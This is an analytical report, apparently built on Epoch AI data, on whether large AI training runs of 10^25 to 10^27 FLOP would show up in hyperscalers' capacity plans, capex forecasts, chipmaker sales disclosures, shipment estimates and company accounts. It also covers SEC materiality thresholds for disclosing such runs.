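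Google could probably fit a 10^27 FLOP run within its laboratory by using about a quarter of the laboratory's chips, without taking any from cloud customers. Meta has no cloud customers, but a run of this size would take a quarter of its running chips. Unless it rented more, it would have to cut back on its laboratory's other work or on the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Microsoft and Amazon have less room because customers have reserved so many of their chips. Epoch AI says it doesn't know how large their own frontier AI efforts are. Unless those laboratories already have several hundred thousand H100e each, the run would have to take chips from products or from the cloud.

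A 10^27 run that lasted 270 days would need about 140,000 chips, which is within the three-point forecasting error for any one quarter. But it would occupy them for three quarters in a row, and an ordinary error is less likely to stay the same size for that long. Comparing plans with results over several consecutive quarters would therefore be a better check than looking for one large miss.

A tenant's run is much harder to find in the hyperscaler's plan, because the plan lists the chips under the tenant's name whatever the tenant does with them. If OpenAI stops some experiments on its Microsoft chips and starts a 10^27 run, Microsoft's plan has the same number of reserved chips as before. Microsoft doesn't lose any sales, since it has already sold that capacity. Instead, the tenant has fewer chips left for research and for its own customers.

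The hyperscaler's plan would change only if the tenant asked for more chips, and tenants do that constantly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was reportedly due to double its spending on computing from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. That increase would cover the cost of a 10^27 run at most prices in the 2026 range. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A 10^27 run would cost 4% to 7% of that. A hyperscaler that saw such a tenant's reservation grow would have no particular reason to suspect a training run, because growth in ordinary use of the tenant's products would look the same.

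When the chips are rented, a government would learn more from the tenant's capacity plan than from the hyperscaler's, because a 10^27 FLOP run would have taken at least a quarter of OpenAI's or Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025.

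## Whether the run would show in chip orders and spending forecasts

A training run on chips that a company already has does not show up in its chip orders. If the company buys a cluster for the run, the purchase adds to its capital expenditure (capex) and to a chipmaker's sales, where an outsider might notice it.

### Runs that need no purchase

A company is unlikely to buy chips specially for a run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, because such a run takes less than 2% of any of the four fleets. Even a 10^27 run may not need a special order. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would take a little over a fifth of their computing power. Some of those TPUs go to Anthropic, but Google could still do such a run on chips it had ordered for general use.

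A hyperscaler can also move older chips from other work to training. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories, so there is plenty to move. The company might buy replacements later, but that purchase would come months after the run started and would look like ordinary growth.

### What a purpose-built cluster costs

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 each. At that price, the cluster for a 90-day run costs about $220 million at 10^25 FLOP, $2.2 billion at 10^26 and $22 billion at 10^27. For the 10^27 run, the cluster would cost about $7 billion if the run lasted 270 days and $65 billion if it lasted 30.

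Newer chips may halve these costs. Broadcom closed $35 billion in financing for a one-gigawatt deployment for Anthropic, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. That is close to New Carlisle's $32 billion per gigawatt, but recent TPUs provide more compute per gigawatt. If the deployment matched the Lake Mariner site's roughly 1,400 H100e per megawatt, each H100e would cost $25,000 and the 10^27 cluster about $11 billion. This assumes that the $35 billion pays for the whole deployment, which is unclear.

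The chips alone cost less. Longport's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU*, an investor site's summary of the research firm's work, puts about 400,000 TPUv7s at about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. A 10^27 run would need about 190,000 of them, which would cost $4.7 billion. The chip cost is the right figure to compare with a chipmaker's sales, and the cost of the whole site with a hyperscaler's capex.

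In October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the four companies' combined capex plans for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. The table divides the cost of each cluster, at the New Carlisle price, by the capex plan of the company that would buy it, using the midpoint if the plan is a range.

| Company | 2026 capex plan, October | 10^25 cluster | 10^26 cluster | 10^27 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
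| Amazon | about $220 billion | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 0.2% | 1.5% | 15% |

Amazon's plan also includes warehouses, delivery vehicles and satellites. Its cloud business made up 72% of its capex in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, so the shares for Amazon would be somewhat higher if the table left out its other businesses.

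A company pays for a cluster once and can use it for years. The 10^27 cluster could do four 90-day runs a year, or none if the company used it to serve customers instead. So even an outsider who spotted the purchase would know only the largest run the company could do on it.

### Capex forecasts and their revisions

Each quarter, executives give investors guidance, a forecast of capex that usually covers the whole year. The next table compares early guidance with the actual result or, for 2026 as a whole, with the latest guidance. The last column gives the run whose cluster would cost as much as the difference, again at $50,000 per H100e.

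| Forecast | Early figure | Result or latest figure | Difference | Equivalent run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $75 billion | $91.5 billion | +$16.5 billion | 7.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta, 2025 | $60–65 billion | $72.2 billion | +$9.7 billion | 4.5 × 10^26 |
| Microsoft, July–September 2025 | $30 billion | $34.9 billion | +$4.9 billion | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Microsoft, July–September 2026 | over $50 billion | $45.2 billion | −$4.8 billion or more | 2.2 × 10^26 |
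| Amazon, 2026 | $200 billion | $220 billion | +$20 billion | 9.3 × 10^26 |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | +$20 billion | 9.3 × 10^26 |
| Meta, 2026 | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | +$15 billion | 6.9 × 10^26 |
| Microsoft, 2026 (since April) | $190 billion | $170 billion | −$20 billion | 9.3 × 10^26 |

The early 2025 figures for Alphabet and Meta come from newsletters on Fitzgerald's site, Platformonomics (2025), and the Microsoft figure for that year comes from Directions on Microsoft. A 10^26 cluster would cost at most half of the smallest difference. A 10^27 cluster would cost slightly more than the largest, but at $25,000 per H100e it would cost less than five of the eight differences.

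Some of these errors are predictable, so the table overstates the noise a little. The three companies that gave full-year guidance at the start of the year (Amazon, Alphabet and Meta) raised it or overspent it every time, by 10% to 22%. The average was 14%, and the figures varied around it by about five percentage points. Allowing for that pattern leaves an uncertainty of about $10 billion on a $200 billion plan, so a $22 billion cluster might stand out. But the pattern is based on only five cases, and a company that planned the cluster in advance would have included it in its first forecast. Amazon's first forecast for 2026 was well above Wall Street's estimates (Angelo, 2026), so there was no agreed baseline to compare it with.

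Revisions to spending forecasts are also poor evidence about chips because they are in dollars. Amazon attributed its extra $20 billion to the higher cost of memory, according to the July edition of Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That is nearly the price of a 10^27 cluster, but it may have bought no additional chips. Microsoft said in April that about $25 billion of its $190 billion forecast came from higher component prices (Platformonomics quotes the call). Alphabet's July increase came mainly from faster delivery of capacity, which means the chips arrived earlier than planned.

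An accounting change can have the same effect. In July, Microsoft began to assume that its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. As a result, more of its data-centre leases became operating leases, which don't count as capex. This lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $15 billion, the price of a cluster for a run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP, without changing what it planned to build.

Some spending never enters a company's capex. Meta will own a fifth of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and will lease them, starting in 2028 and 2029. The other investors' share is about $33 billion, or one and a half times the cost of a 10^27 cluster. Fitzgerald doesn't know whether Meta's own fifth will appear in its reported capex.

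Quarterly spending totals vary too much to reveal a training run. Amazon spent about $55 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and about $79 billion in the third, but its cloud spending rose by only $2.5 billion. The remaining increase of about $21 billion is almost exactly the cost of a 10^27 cluster. It could have gone to warehouses, satellites or late payments for equipment that had already arrived, which the totals don't list separately. Microsoft's quarterly totals also vary because it records the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when the lease begins.

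Capex at the five largest hyperscalers is growing by about 70% a year, according to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. At that rate, spending rises by 11% in about ten weeks, so a 10^27 cluster at Alphabet would look much like a building programme ten weeks ahead of schedule.

### What chipmakers reveal about their customers

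Nvidia publishes more about its sales than the hyperscalers do about their purchases. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. According to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026), $60.1 billion of this came from hyperscalers, with no breakdown by company.

A cluster for a 10^27 FLOP training run would need about 170,000 Blackwells. At the $30,000 to $40,000 per chip used earlier, they would cost $5 billion to $7 billion, or 9% to 12% of the quarter's hyperscale sales. A cluster for a 10^26 FLOP run would be about 1%.

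Even the larger cluster probably wouldn't change Nvidia's total sales. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that demand still exceeded supply. When that is the case, Nvidia sells everything it can make, and a cluster for one company leaves fewer chips for the others.

Nvidia's list of big customers is more detailed but doesn't name them. In the October quarter, three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of revenue. Nvidia publishes whole percentages, and one percentage point is $1.16 billion, so the rounding error for each customer can be up to about $0.6 billion, roughly the price of the chips in a 10^26 cluster.

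The 10^27 cluster would raise a customer's share of Nvidia's revenue by four to six points, but shares move by that much even without such a cluster. The three largest customers had 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the first half of the fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026). The three largest customers' combined share then fell from 44% to 36%, a change of about $9 billion at the October quarter's revenue. Nvidia doesn't say whether they were the same three companies.

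Nvidia's direct customers are not necessarily hyperscalers. *Segment Information* defines them as the companies that buy from Nvidia, including distributors, server makers and some cloud companies. If Microsoft ordered a cluster from a server maker, Nvidia's revenue from the chips would count toward the server maker's share, along with revenue from chips for its other customers.

Broadcom has far fewer customers for its AI chips, so a single order is easier to see. In September 2025 it disclosed a $10 billion order from an unnamed customer. In December it named Anthropic as the buyer and said Anthropic had since ordered another $11 billion, according to *Anthropic's $21B Broadcom Order Signals TPU Momentum vs Nvidia* (2025). SemiAnalysis says it told clients in early August that TPU orders for 2026 had jumped, and that it named Anthropic as a buyer in early September. Anthropic and Google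 confirmed the deal in October.

This is the best public example of a large purchase that outsiders noticed before the buyer announced it. If the first $10 billion bought 400,000 TPUv7s, that is about 920,000 H100e, enough for a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. But the order attracted attention because Google was starting to sell TPUs to outside customers. The same order from Google would have looked routine, because Google was already Broadcom's largest TPU customer. The order also wasn't evidence of a training run, since Anthropic uses its chips to serve users as well.

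Since then, Broadcom's sales have grown so much that an order of this size would stand out less. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports AI chip revenue of $16.7 billion in one quarter and a forecast of $21.7 billion for the next. The expected increase of $5 billion is slightly more than the price of the TPUs for a 10^27 run.

Broadcom expects to supply Anthropic with 5 gigawatts of chip capacity in 2027 and another 10 the year after, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. At Lake Mariner's density, a 10^27 run needs about 0.3 gigawatts, or 6% of the 2027 figure. An earlier filing gave 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027, according to Rallies' *Broadcom to Supply 3.5GW Google TPU Compute for Anthropic Starting 2027*, an item on an investors' news feed. If both figures describe the same purchases, the forecast grew by 1.5 gigawatts in a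 few months, enough for about five such runs.

### Orders placed long before delivery

Companies order chips so far ahead of delivery that it is hard to connect an order with a particular run. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It expects to use $69 billion of this by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year and the rest later. These are Nvidia's purchases, not its customers' orders, but they show how early the industry now has to commit.

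Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that hadn't started. The $924 billion covers several years and includes energy as well as equipment. The cost of a 10^27 cluster would be about 2% of it.

With lead times this long, a company may order chips before it has decided what to train on them. A large order may therefore reflect a general expectation of future demand rather than plans for a particular training run. Google's managers declared an internal emergency after the release of ChatGPT, but the company's spending took more than a year to speed up.

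Outsiders can also see a large change of plan without learning what caused it. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed its building programme, gave up gigawatts of data-centre leases and told investors that capex growth would slow, then reversed that forecast a quarter later. At New Carlisle's density, one gigawatt is about 640,000 H100e, more than a 10^27 run needs. More than a year later, Fitzgerald was still asking why Microsoft had changed its plans.

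### Analysts' shipment estimates

Analysts who estimate chip shipments try to measure chips directly, which avoids the problem of changing prices, but their margins of error are still wide. Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, or 1.5 in each direction. If that applies to the 2 million H100e of TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, the true figure is probably between 1.3 and 3 million. The difference between those two figures is almost four 10^27 clusters.

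The problem remains after adding up several years of shipments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That 1.4 million spread is the size of more than three clusters for 10^27 runs, or about 32 for 10^26 runs.

Revisions to past estimates are a better test than the published ranges, because they show mistakes the analysts actually made. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two revisions in early 2026. In January, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%, after experts told it that Google had moved to newer chips faster than it had assumed. Applied to the fleet at the end of 2025, the revision adds the equivalent of about a million H100s, which is more than two clusters of the size needed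 for a 10^27 FLOP training run.

In March, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed its volumes. The revision reflected no change in Amazon's data centres, yet it removed about 730,000 H100e from the estimate, enough for 1.7 clusters of the size needed for a 10^27 FLOP training run.

Epoch AI has the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates. According to its *Methodology*, it can check them against Nvidia's statement that it shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025. But those are worldwide totals, so they wouldn't change if one hyperscaler received an extra 170,000 Blackwells that would otherwise have gone to another customer.

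Forecasts are less reliable than estimates of past shipments. At the end of 2025, an expert interviewed for Third Bridge's *Wrapping up 2025* expected Google to deploy 2 to 3 million TPUs in 2026. By mid-2026, analysts were forecasting about 4.3 million, according to Rallies' *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units*. That is 1.8 million more than the midpoint of the earlier range. If those additional chips were all TPUv7s, they would provide about 4 million H100e, enough for nine or ten 10^27 runs at the same time.

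The later forecast may be less accurate than the earlier one. According to Epoch AI's figures, Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million TPUs in the second and third quarters of 2026 combined, so it would have to ship 3 million in the other two quarters to reach the forecast of 4.3 million for the year. That looks unlikely, unless the forecast also counts TPUs that Google gets from other suppliers.

Forecasts for later years differ even more. The same analysts expected Google's TPU shipments to pass 35 million in 2028. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* forecasts about 15 million such custom AI chips from all companies combined that year.

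Customs records are a different kind of evidence because two governments record the same shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That sum is smaller than most errors in capex guidance, and analysts could detect it only because they had both countries' records. The method doesn't work for a hyperscaler's cluster in the United States because customs data show which country received the chips but not which company. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

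## Whether the run would show in company accounts

A company's capital expenditure shows when it paid for its chips. Its income statement spreads the cost of using them over several years, so a run on chips bought long ago still adds to reported expenses. Even for a 10^27 FLOP run, the amount is small relative to the totals, and the company would have incurred most of it without the run.

### Where the cost lands

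If the company owns the chips, the largest cost is depreciation, which spreads the price of an asset over its working life (six years for Microsoft's servers). A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 433,000 H100e, which would cost $11 billion to $22 billion at the site prices given earlier, $25,000 to $50,000 per H100e. Ninety days of depreciation would be $0.45 billion to $0.9 billion. The top figure is slightly too high because it includes buildings, which last longer than servers.

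Electricity adds much less. At 1.3 kilowatts per H100, the run uses about 1.2 terawatt-hours, which costs $100 million to $240 million at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. With electricity included, the owner's recorded cost is about $550 million to $1.1 billion.

Renting the same chips would cost $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion, or up to $3.7 billion at 2026 prices. Part of the gap is the rental provider's profit. Spreading the chips' cost over six years may explain some of the rest, because it keeps each year's charge low. The calculation above gives $0.60 to $1.20 per H100-hour, while Epoch AI's estimate of ownership costs for Grok 4 comes to about $2.

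Chips depreciate whether they are training a model, serving one to users or sitting idle. A run on existing chips therefore leaves total depreciation unchanged and can only move cost from one line of the accounts to another. The relevant lines are cost of revenue, which covers delivering products to customers, and research and development (R&D) expense. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft lists "AI training and other infrastructure costs" under R&D, along with depreciation of the equipment its researchers use. If Microsoft moves a block of chips from Azure customers to a training run, the depreciation on those chips should move from cost of revenue to R&D.

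Microsoft immediately expenses the development costs of software it sells until the product is technologically feasible, which it generally considers to happen shortly before release. If it treats AI models the same way, it records nearly all of a run's cost as R&D expense during the run, rather than spreading it over the years the model is on sale.

Rent is an ordinary expense under some contracts, but under a finance lease the renter records the equipment almost as if it had bought it and splits the cost into depreciation and interest. Microsoft's interest expense rose from $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion in the year, mainly because of finance leases. If a run used servers under a finance lease, the interest part of its cost would therefore fall outside operating costs.

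| Who trains, and on whose chips | Where the cost lands | Change in the company's totals |
|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler on its own chips | Depreciation and electricity, within R&D | Only the extra electricity, plus any sales it gives up |
| A hyperscaler on rented chips | Rent within R&D, or depreciation and interest | Higher costs, if it rents extra chips for the run |
| A tenant on a hyperscaler's chips | The tenant's R&D. The hyperscaler records revenue, and depreciation in cost of revenue | None for the hyperscaler, if the tenant had already reserved the chips |

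### What the hyperscalers report about AI compute

Microsoft names AI training in its description of R&D but gives no amount for it. Its R&D expense was $35.6 billion, up $3.1 billion on the year before. The company attributed the increase to computing capacity, AI staff, data and a write-down in its Xbox games business. A 10^27 run at the owner's cost would be between a sixth and a third of the increase, so the increase could include one, but it could equally consist of salaries, small experiments and the Xbox write-down.

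Microsoft also divides its results among three business segments, roughly office software, cloud and personal computing. It reports higher spending on research compute in all three because, it says, the work benefits the whole product range. The cloud segment alone would therefore probably include only part of a training run's cost.

Meta groups its infrastructure costs by type of expense. In its forecast for the year, Meta (2026) listed third-party cloud spending, depreciation and infrastructure operating costs together as the main source of expense growth. The same depreciation figure therefore covers the chips that train a language model and the chips that choose advertisements.

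Alphabet comes closer to reporting a separate figure, since most of its $16.8 billion of shared expenses in 2025 was for AI research. But that total also includes salaries and every kind of experiment.

### The run beside the published totals

The next table compares a run with several of these totals. It uses the run's rental value at older and 2026 prices, which is $14 million to $37 million at 10^25 FLOP and $1.4 billion to $3.7 billion at 10^27. These figures are higher than what an owner would record in its accounts. The depreciation row instead uses only the run's own depreciation.

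| Published total | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's pre-tax profit, $165.9 billion | 0.01–0.02% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.8–2.2% |
| Microsoft's R&D expense, $35.6 billion | 0.04–0.1% | 0.4–1.0% | 4–10% |
| Microsoft's depreciation and amortisation, $38.5 billion | 0.01–0.02% | 0.1–0.2% | 1.2–2.3% |
| Meta's yearly profit, about $81 billion | 0.02–0.05% | 0.2–0.5% | 1.7–4.6% |
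| Alphabet's shared expenses, $16.8 billion | 0.1–0.2% | 0.8–2.2% | 8–22% |

Meta's yearly profit is about $81 billion, estimated by doubling its profit for the first half of 2026. Meta (2026) reported first-quarter net income of $26.8 billion after a tax credit of $5.0 billion, so its pre-tax profit was $21.8 billion. The second quarter's operating profit was $18.8 billion. Net income would be a poor measure because a single tax adjustment in the first quarter was worth $8 billion, several times the cost of a 10^27 run.

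A training run would also be hard to see in Microsoft's pre-tax profit. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI produced a loss of $4.8 billion in the year to June 2025 and a gain of $6.5 billion in the next. That swing of $11.3 billion is at least three times the cost of a 10^27 run at the highest price. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, so their profits can jump for a similar reason. Depreciation moves more steadily, but Microsoft's grew by $9.1 billion in the year, and the run's depreciation would be only 5% to 10% of that increase.

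A run looks larger in quarterly accounts, because its cost is set against only three months of profit. If Meta rented all the chips for a 10^27 run and paid for them within one quarter, the bill would be 7% to 20% of that quarter's operating profit. Meta (2026) reported that operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 was $1.7 billion lower than a year earlier, although revenue was 28% higher. Renting the chips for a 10^27 run would cost about that much, but the fall is not evidence of a run, because Meta's total costs had risen by $15 billion and it was spending heavily on data centres of every kind.

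### When a tenant does the training

When an AI developer rents chips, its training cost is revenue for the cloud provider. OpenAI's bill from Microsoft was about $17 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Spent $34 Billion in 2025 Against $13 Billion in Revenue* (2026). TechSpot reported that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's research spending went to Microsoft that year. A 10^27 run costing $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion would have been 8% to 16% of the total bill and about 1% of Microsoft's $214 billion of cloud revenue for the year to June 2026.

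Such a run may not have brought Microsoft extra money, though, because tenants reserve chips in advance. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion by May 2033, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). It owes these minimums regardless of how much of the capacity it uses or what it uses it for.

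The backlog of signed contracts is no better a guide. Microsoft's commercial backlog rose by 84% in a year to $678 billion. A 10^27 run would equal at most about half a percent of that, and would not add to it unless the tenant signed a new contract. Microsoft might record some of the revenue sooner, because it counts revenue from usage-based cloud services as customers use them. But a tenant with reserved chips would probably keep them busy even without the run.

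### Materiality

The size of the totals in company accounts matters partly because the law does not require companies to list every large training run separately. US securities law requires them to tell investors about material facts. The usual guide to materiality in financial statements is *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In it, SEC staff define a matter as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would consider it important.

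Many companies and auditors had adopted a rule that an error of less than 5% in an item was immaterial unless something egregious had happened, such as theft by senior managers. The SEC's staff accept 5% as a first step, but say that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". In their example, errors have overstated a company's net income by 4%, and its managers can't assume that the errors are immaterial just because the overstatement is below 5%.

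A company whose error falls below the rule-of-thumb limit therefore can't be sure it has complied. The staff say a smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, disguises a change in the trend of earnings, raises managers' bonuses, affects compliance with regulations or conceals an unlawful transaction. A staff bulletin isn't a formal SEC rule, but the staff use it when they review companies' filings. Thomson Reuters (2024) reported that experts who discussed the guidance on its 25th anniversary saw no need to change it.

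On the 5% test alone, a run of 10^25 FLOP is at least a hundred times too small to be material to Microsoft's or Meta's yearly profit, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is at least ten times too small. A 10^27 run stays below 5% at both companies, though it could come close at Meta. At the highest 2026 price, a 10^27 run would exceed 5% only at a company with yearly pre-tax profit below about $74 billion. Official guidelines for particular kinds of disclosure have used thresholds from 1% to 10%. At 1%, the 10^27 run would be material to Meta's profit and possibly to Microsoft's.

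A 10^27 run can exceed 5% of a narrower line such as Microsoft's R&D expense. This doesn't mean that Microsoft would have to disclose it, because the bulletin covers misstatements found in an audit (Federal Register, 1999). The SEC's staff note that other factors may apply when judging materiality for other purposes. If a company correctly records a run as part of its R&D expense, there is no misstatement to assess.

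Recording the cost under the wrong heading would be a misstatement. Suppose Microsoft put $1.1 billion for a 10^27 run into cost of revenue instead of R&D. Its final profit would be right, but its R&D expense would be 3% too low and its gross profit 0.5% too low. The SEC's staff tell companies to check each line and subtotal separately, even when the errors cancel out in the final profit. They also give more weight to an error in a part of the business that managers have described as important to future profits, as hyperscalers' managers often describe AI. An auditor would have to weigh these factors as well as the percentage, but would probably still consider a 3% error in one line minor.

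Companies have a separate duty to keep accurate books "in reasonable detail", which applies even to amounts too small to be material. Reasonable detail means the level that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs. A government with access to the books should therefore find the server purchases and power bills behind even a 10^25 FLOP run. It might not be able to identify the run itself, because one server can do hundreds of jobs in a year and the SEC's guidance doesn't require accountants to record which ones.

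### Working back from accounts to training runs

The best attempt to combine company accounts with training runs covers much smaller companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish their total spending on R&D compute, but they did not break it down by run. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models the companies had released.

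Denain and Wu took each model's FLOP from Epoch AI's database where they could, and converted it to dollars with assumed utilisation and rental prices. They compared each period's spending with the models released in a period one quarter later, because developers spend the money before a model comes out. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible inputs, each time using one price and one utilisation setting for all the models. Sharing these settings widens the range of results, because an error in the price moves every run's cost in the same direction instead of averaging out.

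They compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last column multiplies the two before it.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

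The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation and Z.ai's doesn't, but three companies are too few to confirm or reject it.

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute MiniMax has not disclosed. Denain and Wu estimated that it cost $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They thought this plausible because the Hailuo product brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, the share spent on final runs falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This share is a minimum because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total.

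Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing providers, not the cost of its own servers, so the true total is higher and the share spent on final runs is probably lower. All the shares are based on spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

The method has a more basic weakness when used to find an unannounced run. Denain and Wu knew which runs to count because the companies had published the models. They would have counted a final run for an unpublished model as part of the 77% to 90% of spending that went on other research, and the totals in the listing documents would have been the same.

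The totals do limit how large a run could have been, though. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million to $280 million to rent, which would have used up or exceeded MiniMax's research compute for the year. A reader could rule out such a run from the listing document alone, unless MiniMax used chips outside the reported total. A 10^25 run would have taken 10% to 20%. This method rules out very little for Microsoft, because its R&D expense would cover about ten runs of 10^27 FLOP even at the highest price.

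### Anthropic's listing documents and OpenAI's leaked accounts

Anthropic's listing documents, published in October 2026, give its total spending on compute and infrastructure, a figure that would be valuable from a hyperscaler. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users accounted for at most $0.64 billion more, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for every kind of work, gives no separate figure for training and doesn't explain how it divides the pool.

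If Anthropic spent the same share of the $5.93 billion on final runs as the other three companies, 9.6% to 22.6%, its final runs cost roughly $0.57 billion to $1.3 billion. Converting this to FLOP requires a price for compute. Anthropic spent about $3.4 billion on compute in the first quarter, going by its revenue and Tom's Hardware's figure for revenue per dollar of compute. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's fleet at 1.19 million H100e at the start of the quarter, so the company paid about $1.30 per H100e-hour, or less if the fleet grew. At that price, a 10^27 FLOP run costs about $1.2 billion, and the final runs would total roughly 5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. At the 2026 rental prices used earlier, they would total 1.5 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

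This is a weak estimate. It covers all of Anthropic's final runs over six months, so the largest run could be much smaller than the estimate, and it uses ratios from companies with different budgets. Anthropic could also have spent half of its research compute on one run without changing anything it reported.

Even in a tenant's accounts, other changes in compute spending can easily exceed the cost of a run. Anthropic's compute spending reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The increase of about $4.3 billion from the second quarter is more than a 10^27 run would cost at any of these prices. Anthropic had bought $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and said that customers wanted more than it could supply. Over nine months, its compute spending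 was $14.4 billion higher than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That increase would pay for at least three such runs.

OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so the available figures come from leaked audited accounts. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At first reported them in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which gives research expense of $7.81 billion for 2024. That fits Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for research compute, since the expense also includes salaries.

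Applying the 2024 share of 9.6% to the $10.59 billion of research spending that went to Microsoft in 2025 gives about $1 billion for final runs, or 4 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP at $1.50 to $3.00 per H100-hour. This assumes that all the money paid for compute and that the share stayed the same, although reinforcement learning had become a larger part of training by 2025. The estimate also leaves out anything OpenAI trained on other companies' chips.

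## How the share changes as fleets and runs grow

From one year to the next, a run's share of a fleet changes by the ratio of their growth rates:

share next year = share this year × (growth of the run ÷ growth of the fleet)

If a company's fleet triples in a year and its largest run doubles, the run's share falls by a third. If the fleet doubles and the run triples, the share rises by half. This assumes that the run's length, utilisation and precision stay the same.

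### How fast fleets grow

Published growth rates for AI computing power range from about 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, partly because they cover different periods. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* estimates growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), based on a trend fitted to the computing power that chipmakers sold each quarter. More recent work by Epoch AI found that quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, during the surge that followed ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. One year of sixfold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth average out to 3.3-fold a year, so the two estimates agree, but the more recent 2.5-fold rate is the better guide to future growth.

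A fleet is the sum of all past purchases, so its growth lags behind changes in sales. About 20 million H100e had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, roughly 13 million of them that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, they will add about 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. If sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, the total will grow 2.6-fold. Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold growth in total 8-bit capacity over the year to mid-2026.

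Growth may slow further. Epoch AI has found some sign of this since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026, but they brought in about $20 billion in the quarter to October.

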